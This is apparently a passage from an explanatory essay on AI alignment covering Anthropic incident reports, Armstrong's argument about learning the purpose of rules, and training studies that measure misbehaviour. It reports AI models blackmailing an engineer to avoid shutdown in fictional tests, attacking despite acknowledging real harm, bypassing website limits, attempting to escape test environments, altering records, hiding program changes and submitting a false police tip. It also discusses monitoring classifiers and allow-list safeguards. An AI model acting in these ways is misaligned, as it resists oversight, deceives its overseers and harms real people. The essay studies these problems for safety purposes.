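Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a police statement that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic withheld the names of the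 organisations and some details to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders cannot easily check its overall assessment.

All of this can happen without the model intending harm. In its September assessment of the more serious incidents, Anthropic found that the models had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises it gave them, and that some had tried to stop.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic could have added forms to the list of forbidden actions instead, but cutting off access blocks every workaround on a real website, provided the block holds. However, this also makes the tests less like ordinary use, in which customers want Claude to browse the web. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower safeguard,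 a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person.

### Learning the point of a patch

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggested that a system might learn the purpose of its patches, the rules added to correct its behaviour. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. The designers could instead have the robot treat these rules as examples and infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalisation of this kind, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

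Armstrong hoped that enough examples might teach a system restrictions quite unlike the examples themselves, such as a ban on imprisoning children. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a system that prefers simple explanations will probably learn it. But the system might learn the wrong lesson for the same reason. If people reward it by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler explanation of the rewards than "do what people want", and could lead the system to manipulate them.

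The rules in the vase story are arguably narrower than any sensible designer would write. A person who tells a child off for breaking a white vase doesn't expect to repeat the lesson for blue ones. Today's language models can certainly understand a general rule against breaking things, but they won't necessarily follow it. In one of its September tests, Anthropic edited a record of an incident to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but attacked anyway.

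Two studies from May 2026 give some evidence about when training carries over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them all the same further training. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. The same examples can therefore teach different lessons, as Armstrong feared, but developers can influence which one a model learns.

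In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of material and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
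| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Armstrong hoped that a system would infer the purpose of its restrictions from examples, but the 15% figure suggests that Sonnet 4 mostly failed to. It did much better when the examples included the reasons.

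Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas like those in the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also behaved best overall in a broader automated audit, while training on the dilemmas brought no improvement outside the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

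The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to agree with its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and is separate from the rules for the safety classifiers. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

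These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some methods carried over better than others. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encouraged it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic noted substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but described other misbehaviour, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

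### Avoiding an opponent of one's own making

The designers of an AI system have some control over whether it searches for ways round its restrictions, whereas a bank has no control over whether thieves exist. Some alignment researchers therefore argue that designers should not build a system that works against its restrictions and then rely on the restrictions to hold. If the system is searching for ways round them, the designers have already made a mistake, and a more capable system will search better. Designers should still ask how each restriction could fail, as a security engineer would, because they may have built an opponent without realising it.

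The same researchers prefer to list what a system may do rather than what it must not do. If the navigation program could use only roads that the town had approved for through traffic, a new residential street would be off limits from the start. CaMeL's security rules apply a similar idea to language-model agents. But an approved list makes a system less useful by excluding harmless options that nobody thought to approve, and the optimiser can still pick an extreme option from the list, such as sending a whole town's traffic down an approved road that is far too narrow for it.

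It is harder to find out whether a system is working against its restrictions. If developers train it on a test until it passes, they may remove the behaviour only from situations like the test, as Kutasov and colleagues found, and they can no longer rely on the test to warn them of the behaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas closely resembling the blackmail test. Anthropic used other material to improve later models, so a good result on that test is better evidence of how they will behave in situations their training did not cover.
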